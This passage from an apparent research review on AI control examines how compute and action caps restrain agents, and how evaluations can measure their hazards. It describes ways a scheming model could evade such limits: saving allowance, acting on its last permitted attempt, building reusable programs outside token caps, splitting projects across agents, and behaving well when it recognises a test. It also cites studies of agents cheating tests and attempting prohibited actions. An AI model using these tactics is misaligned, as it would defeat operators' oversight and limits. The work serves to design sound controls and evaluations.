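Bogdanov and colleagues analysed the hazard of an early claim, meaning the probability that an agent claims at a given step if it hasn't done so before. The hazard was highest at the start, when 6.2% of agents claimed. If 93.8% got past that point and 82.4% reached the end, the average hazard over the other 19 steps was about 0.7%. Even a hazard this small can make long waits unlikely, because at a constant 0.7% only about a quarter of the agents that got past the start would still be waiting after another 200 steps.

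But most of that impatience came from the personas. At any given step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for one playing a senior. Without personas, nearly all the agents waited, so a model with no role to play may have a close to zero chance of claiming at any given step, at least over 20 steps.

The same team studied one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in more detail in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026). Across 19,200 runs, 75.9% of agents waited to the end and 12.5% claimed at the start. Completion again approached 100% without personas. The two papers may share data, since both report exactly 15 invalid runs and similar numbers of early claims by this model, so the smaller study is not an independent confirmation.

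Some other findings from the smaller study were weaker in the larger one. Requiring Gemini to question itself before deciding raised its odds of claiming by 42%, but the increase across all eight models was 10%. Gemini's odds of claiming were 22% lower when it couldn't see other agents, while the eight models together showed no clear difference. An operator can't assume that seeing others give in will make copies of a model impatient, or that making a model reflect will change how long it waits.

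*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that researchers can estimate the hazards of agent behaviour from large numbers of runs. The studies are weaker evidence about saving, because the game offered a certain reward at a known time, with no risk that anyone would replace the agent first, so waiting was the better choice. The models had also probably read about the original experiment many times in training.

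A harder version would add a chance of losing everything at each step. If waiting 20 steps raises the reward from one to two, waiting gives a higher expected reward only when that chance is below about 3.4% per step, because 0.966 to the twentieth power is about one half. Varying the risk around this point would show whether a model weighs the chance of replacement or just prefers to wait. Another useful experiment would let agents carry unused allowance from one task to the next, which neither marshmallow study did. Most of the eight models were small or well behind the strongest ones of 2026, so newer models might behave differently.

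### Ability and willingness

All these experiments measured skills that the agents used because someone asked them to. Users asked for an hour of work, researchers asked for an estimate, and the agents in the marshmallow game were told that waiting would be rewarded. None of the agents had to decide on its own to track a limit, or hide that it was tracking one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko make the same distinction and caution that neither stopping early nor sleeping is evidence that an agent is evading its monitors.

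A public investigation from September 2026 reported that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs had tried to find out when their runs would end. If the report is right, some agents look for this information without a user asking them to, but it is still unclear what they would do with it.

A high score is more informative than a low one. Astra's results show that at least one model can keep to a schedule closely enough to work just under a rate limit if it has a reason to. Fable's low score could reflect either a lack of skill or a habit of stopping when the work is done. Its better pacing on open-ended tasks suggests that the habit plays a large part. A scheming model might also do badly on purpose if it suspected that operators would use the result to set its limits.

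## Measurements of what a compute cap takes away, and for how long

A compute cap restrains a model only if the model could do more with a larger allowance. In 2026, several research groups measured how success on ordinary tasks rises with an agent's token or dollar budget. Most of them wanted to make tests fairer, but their curves also show what a cap would take away from a capable model.

What a compute cap takes away depends on which computation it counts. A cap on training limits the computation used to make a model, so it affects what the model can do but doesn't restrict the finished model's work. A cap on a running model limits the computation it uses, either in each run or across all runs. Under a cap of $10 per run, with no limit on the number of runs, a model could spend $2,600 in 260 runs.

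### Success as the budget grows

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than tests usually allow (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit several answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct.

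| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
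| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the logarithm of the budget increase, because the budgets grew by very different factors. For the same proportional increase, TerminalBench gained almost as much as FrontierMath. Its gain in the fourth column is small because its budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, a cap at the usual budget barely lowers scores. The two largest gains are uncertain because their ranges are nearly as wide as the gains, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems.

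A cap set well below the usual budget reduces performance more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%.

Larger token budgets produce some of the steadiest gains on computer security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests that the institute and the security company Irregular ran on their private sets of challenges. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a cap of $60 per run would not have stopped any of them.

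The curves keep rising partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A cap therefore cuts off the longest projects first. With 50 million tokens, the strongest models succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. Cutting the budget to 2.5 million tokens reduces that task length to about 2 hours.

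Some software projects need far more than either budget. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Many software benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 per task, but one MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt for its public ranking. A cap of $10 per run would interrupt such a run almost immediately.

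### Where the curves flatten

METR, which measures what AI agents can do, points out that a single score is enough when results hardly change with the amount of compute used (METR, 2026). In its original study of software tasks, METR gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. It now runs each task six times, up to a token and time limit, and then checks whether the budget was sufficient, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that the gains AISI found in security extend to all software work.

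An agent can also hit a cap often without losing much to it. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an international testing exercise, an unnamed model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of security challenges. A much larger token budget barely raised its success rate. The agent was stuck, but an operator who saw only the frequent cut-offs might conclude that the cap was holding back a capable agent.

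*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found, by contrast, that success on Cybench rose with both money and tokens, though unevenly. The two studies may differ because they tested different models. AISI says extra budget rarely changed results for models released before November 2025, and on FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off earliest. A cap that has no effect on the current model may therefore still limit the next one.

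*Beyond Success Rate* also tested agents on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security investigations. Agents that spent more did not reliably do better. They often used the extra budget to run more searches after missing the crucial piece of evidence.

A curve can also flatten because the model has finished the task. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it seemed unable to go further, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. A cap above the point where Mythos Preview levels off would not reduce its ability. A lower cap would, but it would also stop honest work of similar length.

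An operator who only wants to avoid waste can choose a cap more easily. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because attempts that will fail anyway run for longer. A cap near the budget where this cost is lowest saves money and keeps most of the useful work, but it also allows any harmful task that costs no more than the useful ones.

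### When the model knows the cap

Most of these curves come from long runs in which researchers later counted the successes that came within each smaller budget, though the agents were not trying to stay within those budgets. METR notes that people work differently when they have a day than when they have a week, and recommends telling agents their budget. It is unclear how much this would change the results. Under the known-rules assumption, a model would choose a quicker method when it had a smaller budget, so the curves may overstate what a tight cap takes away. The models in *BAGEN* often misjudged how much more budget they would need, so they might not gain much from being told their limit.

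A model can get around a per-run cap by making more attempts. METR quotes results for AlphaCode, a program-writing system that solved almost no problems on its first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem, and over 30% with a million. Each attempt could fit within a per-run cap, and only a cap on the total would limit the number of attempts. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr observes that performance within a single attempt usually levels off over time, but that more, shorter attempts could match it.

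Extra attempts help most when there is a way to tell which one succeeded. A model can run code it has written to see whether it works, but it can't easily check a business forecast. METR cites research in which gains levelled off after several hundred samples when no automatic check was available. If a scheming model's failed attempts leave traces, each one also gives reviewers another chance to notice.

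McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several short ones under the same total budget. Short attempts worked best for self-contained questions and worst for tasks where earlier steps change the files or systems the agent is working on. For these tasks, a per-run cap may considerably reduce what the agent can do if the operator wipes everything between runs.

If files survive the end of a run, the model can carry on where it stopped. In the same experiments, the software replaced the earlier part of an attempt with a summary whenever the working text exceeded 130,000 tokens, which let models continue to budgets of 10 or 30 million tokens. A model with access to lasting storage could write a similar summary for its next run. The researchers tested summaries only within a run, but the method doesn't seem to require a continuous run. To limit the total computation used on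 such a project, an operator has to count it across all runs.

### A running model gets more from the same cap

Even a total cap weakens over time. AISI estimates that, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, the length of the security tasks that the strongest models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. If that pace continued, in about 13 months a model limited to 2.5 million tokens could complete 14-hour tasks, the current length for models given 50 million tokens.

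An operator who chooses the smaller budget today therefore postpones that level of ability by about a year. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the cap takes away a growing share of what the newest models could do. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement between generations to models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Savings in tokens were smaller and less even.

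A cap in dollars also weakens if the price of each unit of computation falls. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues examined how the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score changed. To separate technical progress from cheaper hardware and tougher competition, they looked at models whose weights anyone can download, since many companies can offer these and profit margins are thin. After they adjusted for falling hardware prices, the price of reaching a given score still fell by a factor of about three a year.

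*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of how fast the price of a given performance on graduate-level science questions is falling. Excluding hardware improvements, it falls by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Hardware contributes a further factor of about 1.3, for a total fall of about 4.2 times a year. At that rate, a cap of $100 buys after a year what used to cost about $420. The confidence interval gives a range of $200 to $880 if the hardware figure is exact. To hold the purchased performance constant, the operator would have to lower the cap to about $24. Prices for closed models have fallen faster, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to stronger competition.

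Other methods give much faster declines in cost. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that ranges from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. Ruiloba Portilla also calculated the decline in the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. That cost depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token, and its median decline was a factor of 73 a year. A weighted average gave 32,000, but this fell to 27 when he left out one score level where an expensive early reasoning model distorted the trend. These figures are too unstable for an operator to schedule cuts to the cap in advance. Rerunning the same tests under the cap with each new model would be more reliable.

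The newest AI achievements can be expensive even as the price of older ones falls. *The Price of Progress* concludes that "achieving frontier performance continues to demand higher frontier expenditure." Longer tasks may account for much of that increase. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates costs that rise because tasks are longer from costs that rise for the same amount of human work. Using METR's data, it compares the cost of an agent with the cost of a person on the longest tasks each model completes half the time, and finds that the ratio is not rising. A fixed dollar cap can therefore permit more each year and still exclude the longest projects that the newest models could complete. For an operator worried about a particular harmful project, the important date is when its cost drops below the cap.

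### Caps on training

A government can cap training much more easily than it can cap every running copy of a model. Ruiloba Portilla examines a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The proposal would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and oversight for those above 10²², and prohibit using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

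Better training methods weaken such a cap because developers can make a stronger model with the same number of operations. *Efficiency vs Capability* collects estimates of how quickly this happens. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every nine months (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 months), so efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 a year (range: 1.4 to 8).

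Another estimate puts the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 6,930. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training account for a factor of 2,700, and the rest for a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year. A developer held to a fixed budget may get less from the scale-dependent changes than one whose training runs keep growing. If efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5 each year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would match one that needs 10²⁶ today. At 9% a year, it would match one that needs only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ today.

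*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures capability on a common scale. It finds that the capability achievable with a fixed amount of training compute rises by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. The fastest estimate is sixteen times the slowest, so nobody can say with much confidence how long a particular cap on training compute will keep models below a given capability.

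A developer can also make up for less training by letting the finished model work for longer. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed about 111,000 tokens to reach 70% on a test of graduate-level science, while those trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more computation, or about 25 times, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

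There is a limit to how much extra tokens can make up for less training. In every period of Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off once models used enough tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget. He compares groups of different models, so other differences between them may contribute to these results. A cleaner comparison uses two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. The larger model generally scored higher, and on a scientific programming test it gained about five times as much from each additional token. On another test, the smaller model gained more. A cap on training compute therefore limits what extra tokens can achieve, and a cap on the running model's compute limits how far those tokens can make up for less training.

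A training cap may also miss the computation a running model uses to write training data for its successor. Ruiloba Portilla considers this more worrying because falling prices make good training data cheaper. He finds that the conditions for this practice exist, but he can't tell from public data whether developers are using it to improve each generation.

### Programs that outlast the run

A running model can also use its compute to build something reusable, such as a program or a smaller model. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could replace their own compute-heavy work with a program that needs little compute. Ten models were given three repetitive jobs: finding product details in shop listings, judging whether products matched a search, and detecting text written by AI. Each job had between 2.6 million and 5.6 million items. An agent had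 ten hours, one graphics processor and five million tokens, with output tokens counting double and reused input counting a tenth. The token budget was far too small for the agent to read every item itself, so it had to write a program or train a small model to do most of the work.

Each model did each job twice, for 60 runs in total. In 48 runs, the agent scored clearly below what the same model achieved by answering items one at a time. In 31 runs, it also did worse than a fixed script that used the same number of tokens to train a small model. Only six runs kept at least 95% of the original performance.

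The savings could still be large. Claude Opus 5 kept over 95% of its performance on product details for $31.40, while answering every item directly would have cost an estimated $27,914, about 889 times as much. On product searches, it kept 82% for $26.28 instead of $17,273. A $100 cap would cover about 15,000 of the 2.6 million search items if the model answered them directly, but the program handled all of them for about a quarter of that amount.

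The token budget did restrict the building of these programs. The software stopped 21 runs at the limit, and eight of those had produced no complete answer, even though the agents could check how many tokens they had left. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off. Opus 5 then detected AI-written text better than it had by judging items directly, but 47 of all 60 runs still fell clearly short of direct performance. The main obstacle for most agents was building a good program.

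Once the model has built a program, a cap on the model's tokens no longer limits the program's use. The finished programs almost never called the model again, so they used processor time but hardly any tokens. If a program survives the end of a run, the model can use it in the next run without building it again. The bucket size limits how many unused permits carry over, but it doesn't limit the use of saved programs.

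This way of saving compute would help a scheming model with projects that have a large repetitive part, such as searching millions of company messages for useful information. It would help less with projects that need fresh judgement at every step, but the three jobs did not test any of that kind. Although Sonthalia and colleagues let the agents choose their method, they set the jobs and a budget too small for reading every item. The results therefore don't show whether a model would build such a program for its own purposes or keep one hidden.

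An operator can count the processor time that saved programs use, but an efficient program may do a great deal before it reaches any cap that leaves room for normal work. Deleting programs between runs would force the model to spend compute rebuilding them, but it would also remove useful tools that honest agents have built. A limit on actions still applies if the program's calls pass through the same proxy as the model's own. A program that sorts a million messages with almost no compute would then still need a permit for each one it tries to send.

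## How evaluations represent a model that knows its limits

When a single action can cause harm, a limit on actions only restricts how many times an agent can try. To set the limit, an operator needs to know how often the agent will overstep its authority. Operators usually learn this from evaluations, in which researchers run the agent many times on test tasks and record what happens. In red-team evaluations of AI safeguards, an informed adversary tries to defeat the safeguard, and researchers weigh the harm against the useful work lost. Most other evaluations test an ordinary model under a single limit. Their results can badly mislead an operator about a model that takes the limit into account when it plans, because its chance of overstepping may depend on how many attempts it has left.

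### Four ways an attempt can end

In a single-author preprint, Bouke describes a run as a series of attempts, up to a budget of K. In each attempt, the agent may complete the task as authorised, stop safely (by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person), cause an out-of-scope effect, or continue to the next attempt. The first three outcomes end the run. If the agent is still going after K attempts, the budget ends the run, so what the agent would have done next is unknown.

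Each ending has a hazard, which is its chance of happening at an attempt that the run reaches. The hazards are s for completion, g for a safe stop and e for an out-of-scope effect, and h is their sum. A monitor that can shut the agent down adds another hazard to h. The endings compete, because an agent that finishes its task on the third attempt can't cause an out-of-scope effect on the fourth.

If the hazards are constant, a run survives its first t − 1 attempts with probability (1 − h)^(t−1), and the agent oversteps on attempt t with e times that probability. Adding up all K attempts gives the chance of an out-of-scope effect within the budget:

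P(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

Suppose completion and an out-of-scope effect each have a hazard of 0.01 per attempt, and the agent never stops safely. The total hazard h is then 0.02, and the chance of an out-of-scope effect within ten attempts is 9.1% (Bouke prints 0.092). If both hazards are ten times as large, the chance rises to 44.6%, because far more runs end within ten attempts. With unlimited attempts, the chance in both cases is the out-of-scope hazard e divided by h, or 50%.

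Turning the formula around gives the largest safe budget. For a tolerance ε below e/h, it is

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

If both hazards are 0.01, a 5% tolerance allows five attempts, because five give a 4.8% chance of an out-of-scope effect and six give 5.7%.

Five attempts per agent may still be far too many for a company with many agents. If a hundred agents act independently and make five attempts each, the chance that at least one oversteps is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^100, or about 99%. With one attempt each, it is still 63%. For a 5% chance at five attempts each, e would have to be about 0.0001, a hundredth of the assumed value. If the agents don't act independently, the chance under Bouke's formulas can be anywhere from 4.8%, when they all overstep in the same circumstances, to 100%.

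Giving an agent a safe way to stop can greatly reduce cheating when it can't complete its task. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one part of it, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. The figures don't show whether this option raised the hazard of stopping or changed the model's behaviour in some other way. They also come from a model that took the honest option when it had one, and a scheming model may decline it whenever it expects to gain by continuing.

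Bouke splits e further into a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope and b is the chance that the attempt succeeds. In a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, which Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. An evaluation that recorded only successes would miss half of the runs with attempts. Tightening permissions can lower b, and therefore e, but the size of the drop depends on which actions the agent attempts. Blocking half of the prohibited actions halves the success rate of an agent that picks among them at random, but may not affect an agent that knows which ones the software blocks.

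### When the hazard depends on the attempts left

The formula for P(K) lets an evaluator measure a rate at one cap and calculate it for another, if the hazards don't change with the cap. Bouke points out that the hazards may change if the agent knows its budget, because they can then depend on how many attempts remain. The measured rate is still correct for the tested cap, but evaluators can't use it to calculate the rate at other caps.

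Suppose an evaluation finds an out-of-scope effect in 4.9% of runs with a cap of ten attempts. A constant 0.5% chance of such an effect on each attempt would produce that rate, if nothing else ends a run early. So would an agent that never oversteps on its first nine attempts but does so 4.9% of the time on the tenth, because it knows the tenth is its last. The operator then halves the cap to five.

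| Where the hazard falls | One run of ten attempts | One run of five attempts | Two runs of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on every attempt | 4.9% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Wholly on the last permitted attempt | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

Halving the cap protects against the agent with the constant hazard but not against the other agent, which makes its last attempt sooner. If the operator makes up for the smaller cap by starting twice as many runs, that agent gets two last attempts, and the risk nearly doubles.

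A smaller cap can even increase the risk within a single run. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of completing its task on each attempt before the last. Only 39% of runs then reach a tenth attempt, so if the agent oversteps in 4.9% of all runs, it does so in 12.6% of the runs that get there. With a cap of five, 66% of runs reach the last attempt, and the same 12.6% rate means the agent oversteps in 8.3% of all runs. Bouke's claim that a larger budget never lowers the chance of an out-of-scope effect, whatever the hazards, is true for a fixed series of hazards but can fail when the hazards change with the budget.

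An evaluator can tell the two agents in the table apart by running them at both caps and comparing the totals. The evaluator needs about 950 runs at each cap to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.9% to 2.5% at the 5% significance level. Recording the attempt on which each effect occurs greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Under a constant hazard, just under a tenth of the effects fall on the last of ten attempts, so the chance that three effects all fall there is roughly one in a thousand. At a rate of 4.9%, about 60 runs produce three effects on average.

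Under a cap of 10 attempts, an agent might overstep on its tenth because it has no attempts left, or because nine failures have used up its legitimate options. Testing the agent again under a different cap can separate these explanations. If the cap rises to 20 and the agent oversteps on its twentieth attempt instead, it is responding to the end of its budget.

### Evidence that a known end changes behaviour

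Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a harmless task in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. Their agents answered questions using a search tool, which in some runs returned only irrelevant text. Each agent had eight actions, including giving its answer. Three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) recognised the results as useless but rarely stopped searching because of them.

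The researchers then stated the budget, showed a countdown, and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the search tool failed throughout, the small models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. Doubling the budget moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made about twice as many searches but were no more successful. An evaluator who gave them sixteen actions and looked only at the first eight would have missed at least half of the answers.

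A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reacted much less. With a stated budget of eight actions, it typically answered around the sixth, and doubling the budget delayed the answer by only one action. An evaluator would have to measure this effect separately for each model.

Large differences between models also appear in repeated games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt specified that the game would last ten rounds. A player who defects in an early round risks retaliation, but the other player cannot retaliate after the tenth.

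In a ten-round game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Someone who saw only Gemini 3 Pro's first nine rounds would have had no sign that it would always defect in the tenth. Defecting is a legitimate move in the game, so these results don't measure willingness to harm an operator, but they show that a model can stop cooperating entirely when it knows an interaction is about to end.

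Small models may be poor stand-ins for large ones in tests of how models respond to a known limit. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared games of a known length with games that continued after each round with a stated probability. A model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was uncertain, while smaller models behaved the same in both kinds of game. The paper attributes the difference to a learned association, because the larger model didn't reason backwards from the last round. A test of the 32-billion-parameter model could therefore miss behaviour that appears in stronger models.

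Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* that telling an agent its limit had almost no effect. They ran two open models on program repairs 5,835 times, varying whether tokens were capped and whether a sentence stated the cap. They also tested a placebo sentence, which was neutral, equally long and didn't mention a budget. In the main comparison, the cap left room for about two attempts.

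| Condition | Repairs completed |
|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% |
| Cap, no extra sentence | 53.5% |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap, sentence stating the cap | 57.9% |

Without the neutral sentence as a comparison, disclosure would have appeared to produce a gain of 4.4 percentage points. The difference between disclosure and the neutral sentence was −2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. Adding any sentence seems to have helped, but the experiment doesn't show why.

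This is consistent with the search experiment. Nabi and colleagues limited tokens, and they note that disclosure might matter more for a limit on rounds, which an agent can count. They also measured how many tasks the agents finished, which can stay flat while the timing of answers changes. In the search experiment, doubling the stated budget shifted the agents' answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving their success. The experiment's main comparison of prompts had no neutral sentence as a control, so some of the difference between the agents that knew the budget and those that didn't may come from the added text. The effect of doubling the budget is more convincing because both groups had received the same kind of prompt.

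### What a test has to contain

To detect a harmful project spread across agents, a test needs a total budget for all the agents and a measure of their combined effect. If each of fifty agents has only its own budget and score, the evaluator may record fifty harmless fragments of the project. Bouke proposes comparing groups that can share their findings with groups that can't, at the same total budget. Without sharing, and if the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of N agents oversteps is 1 − (1 − P(K))^N, where P(K) is the chance that a single agent does. A higher rate in the groups that share would suggest that sharing helps agents overstep.

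The assumption that violations are independent needs its own check. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of agents in a relay, with the second agent continuing in the workspace the first had left. The first agent broke the rules in 16.9% of 1,600 relays and the second in 11.5%. Both broke them in 8.5% of relays, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the violations were independent. The agents weren't necessarily cooperating, since both worked on the same task and some tasks were riskier than others.

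This dependence lowers the chance that at least one agent oversteps from about 26% to 20%, because the violations cluster in the same relays. But it more than quadruples the chance of a harm that requires both agents to overstep. Testing each agent alone and multiplying the results would therefore underestimate the risk of such harm in a project divided between them.

A test of timing has to tell the agent what a deployed agent could find out, including the size of the limit, when it resets, and which checks have already happened. In the inspection game, the inspected party can count the remaining checks, so a model that has never seen a check used up faces a different choice. An evaluator could show some agents a record in which reviewers have used their last check for the week, show others a record with several checks left, and compare the two groups' hazards. If the operator commits to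 a random schedule in deployment, the test should use that schedule and describe it to the agent.

A test of disclosure also needs a placebo, as Nabi and colleagues showed, but theirs would be a poor choice for studying scheming. It was a neutral sentence telling the model that its task was part of a batch of automated evaluations, which they acknowledge may itself have changed the model's behaviour. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test would produce reassuring results in the placebo group, whatever it does elsewhere. Several neutral sentences that don't mention testing would be safer.

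Testing whether an agent saves its allowance requires runs longer than one allowance period. If a daily allowance resets at midnight, a run of several days can show whether the agent uses two allowances in quick succession, but a six-hour run that starts in the morning ends before the reset. The evaluator should also let some agents carry over unused allowance and others not, and should let files survive between sessions if they do so in deployment. Shortening the period from a day to ten minutes would make the test cheaper, but it would also change how hard it is to keep track of the period, a skill in which *AgentTime* found large differences between models.

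Some agents will still be waiting when a run ends, however long it is. Bogdanov and colleagues recorded agents that never took the early marshmallow as having waited at least 20 steps, without assuming they would have waited forever. Statisticians call such a run censored. An evaluation that records a censored run as safe does not distinguish an agent that would act on the third day from one that would never act.

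Finally, the test needs several caps, each with the limit hidden from the agent in some runs and disclosed in others. Bouke suggests using the results at some caps to predict the rate at a held-out cap. If the prediction fails only when the agent knows the limit, the hazards probably depend on that knowledge, and the operator has to test the cap the agent will face.

Large numbers of clean runs provide less assurance than they appear to. If 1,000 independent runs produce no out-of-scope effect, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate per run is at most 0.3%. At that rate, a hundred agents would still have a 26% chance of at least one out-of-scope effect. Showing with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5% would take about 5,800 clean runs. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, all the runs are clean for the same reason, so more of them add very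 little assurance.

### What 102 evaluations recorded

Alongside an audit of incidents, Bouke examined 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 to see whether they recorded enough to estimate these hazards. All let an agent act over more than one step. They cover several kinds of failure, including specification violations, in which an agent satisfies the test's checker without doing what the task required.

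| What the evaluation did | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Recorded an out-of-scope effect or a specification violation | 87 |
| Treated safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Recorded both | 20 |
| Merged an exhausted budget with failure | 79 |
| Did not state whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |
| Had several agents acting | 15 |
| Recorded blocked attempts separately from successful ones | 11 fully, 12 partly |
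| Released step-by-step records | 20 in full, 6 in part |

When an evaluation counts an exhausted budget as an ordinary failure, its results hide how many attempts the agent made. Suppose an evaluation with a cap of ten attempts per run reports 30 completed tasks, 10 out-of-scope effects and 60 failures, and that the runs with a completion or an effect lasted five attempts on average. If the 60 failed runs all used their full budget, the agents made 800 attempts in total, and the average hazard of an out-of-scope effect was 1.25% per attempt. If the agents in those 60 runs gave up after two attempts each, the total was 320 and the hazard was 3.1%. A larger cap would give agents that ran out of attempts more chances to overstep, but would make no difference to those that had already given up.

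No evaluation's public release includes everything needed to estimate all the hazards. The most complete release contains 840 runs with caps of 20 and 32 turns, and records attempted as well as successful violations. But it has no category for stopping safely, and the agents weren't told about the caps that the software enforced. Its results therefore describe agents that don't know their limits, contrary to the known-rules assumption.

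The counts are approximate. When a second reader checked 30 of the evaluations without seeing the first reader's answers, the two agreed 90% of the time on whether an evaluation recorded an out-of-scope outcome and 87% on whether it recorded safe stopping in any form. They agreed only 73% to 77% of the time on some other questions, such as whether it separated an exhausted budget from failure. Bouke reports that if every unclear answer went the other way, as many as 38 evaluations could count as treating safe stopping as a separate outcome, anywhere from 19 to 27 as recording both outcomes, and up to 90 as merging an exhausted budget with failure. The last count also includes evaluations that didn't mention the distinction.

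Bouke designed both the model and the audit questions, so the evaluations were bound to look incomplete by a standard that most of them were never meant to meet. An evaluation can rank agents well without reporting hazards. The audit also left out much of what a test of an informed model needs, including refilling allowances, carry-over and past checks, so it can't show how many evaluations could have detected saving. Thirty evaluations had a budget that Bouke considered usable for estimating hazards, but a single cap of at least five attempts was enough to qualify, so fewer than thirty may have compared several caps.

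### Why old logs can't replace live runs

Live tests are expensive, so an operator might try to predict the effect of a new cap by applying it to finished runs, as *Beyond Success Rate* does for ordinary security tasks. This removes much of the random variation between runs, but the agents in those runs, like those behind most of the compute curves, weren't working under the smaller budget.

The method is badly wrong for the agent that oversteps only on its last attempt. All the out-of-scope effects in the recorded ten-attempt runs occurred on the tenth attempt, so cutting each run to five removes them all. The estimated rate under a cap of five is therefore zero, while the true rate is still 4.9%.

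Zhao and colleagues work out when records of past runs are enough to determine the effect of changing a gate, a program that blocks an action if a monitor scores it as too risky. Their method replays each recorded run under the new gate until the first action that the new gate would treat differently. If there is no such action, the recorded outcome stands. If the new gate would have ended the run, the operator states how to value a stopped run. If the agent would have continued, the record doesn't show what it would have done next, so the operator needs comparable cases, new runs or a worst-case bound.

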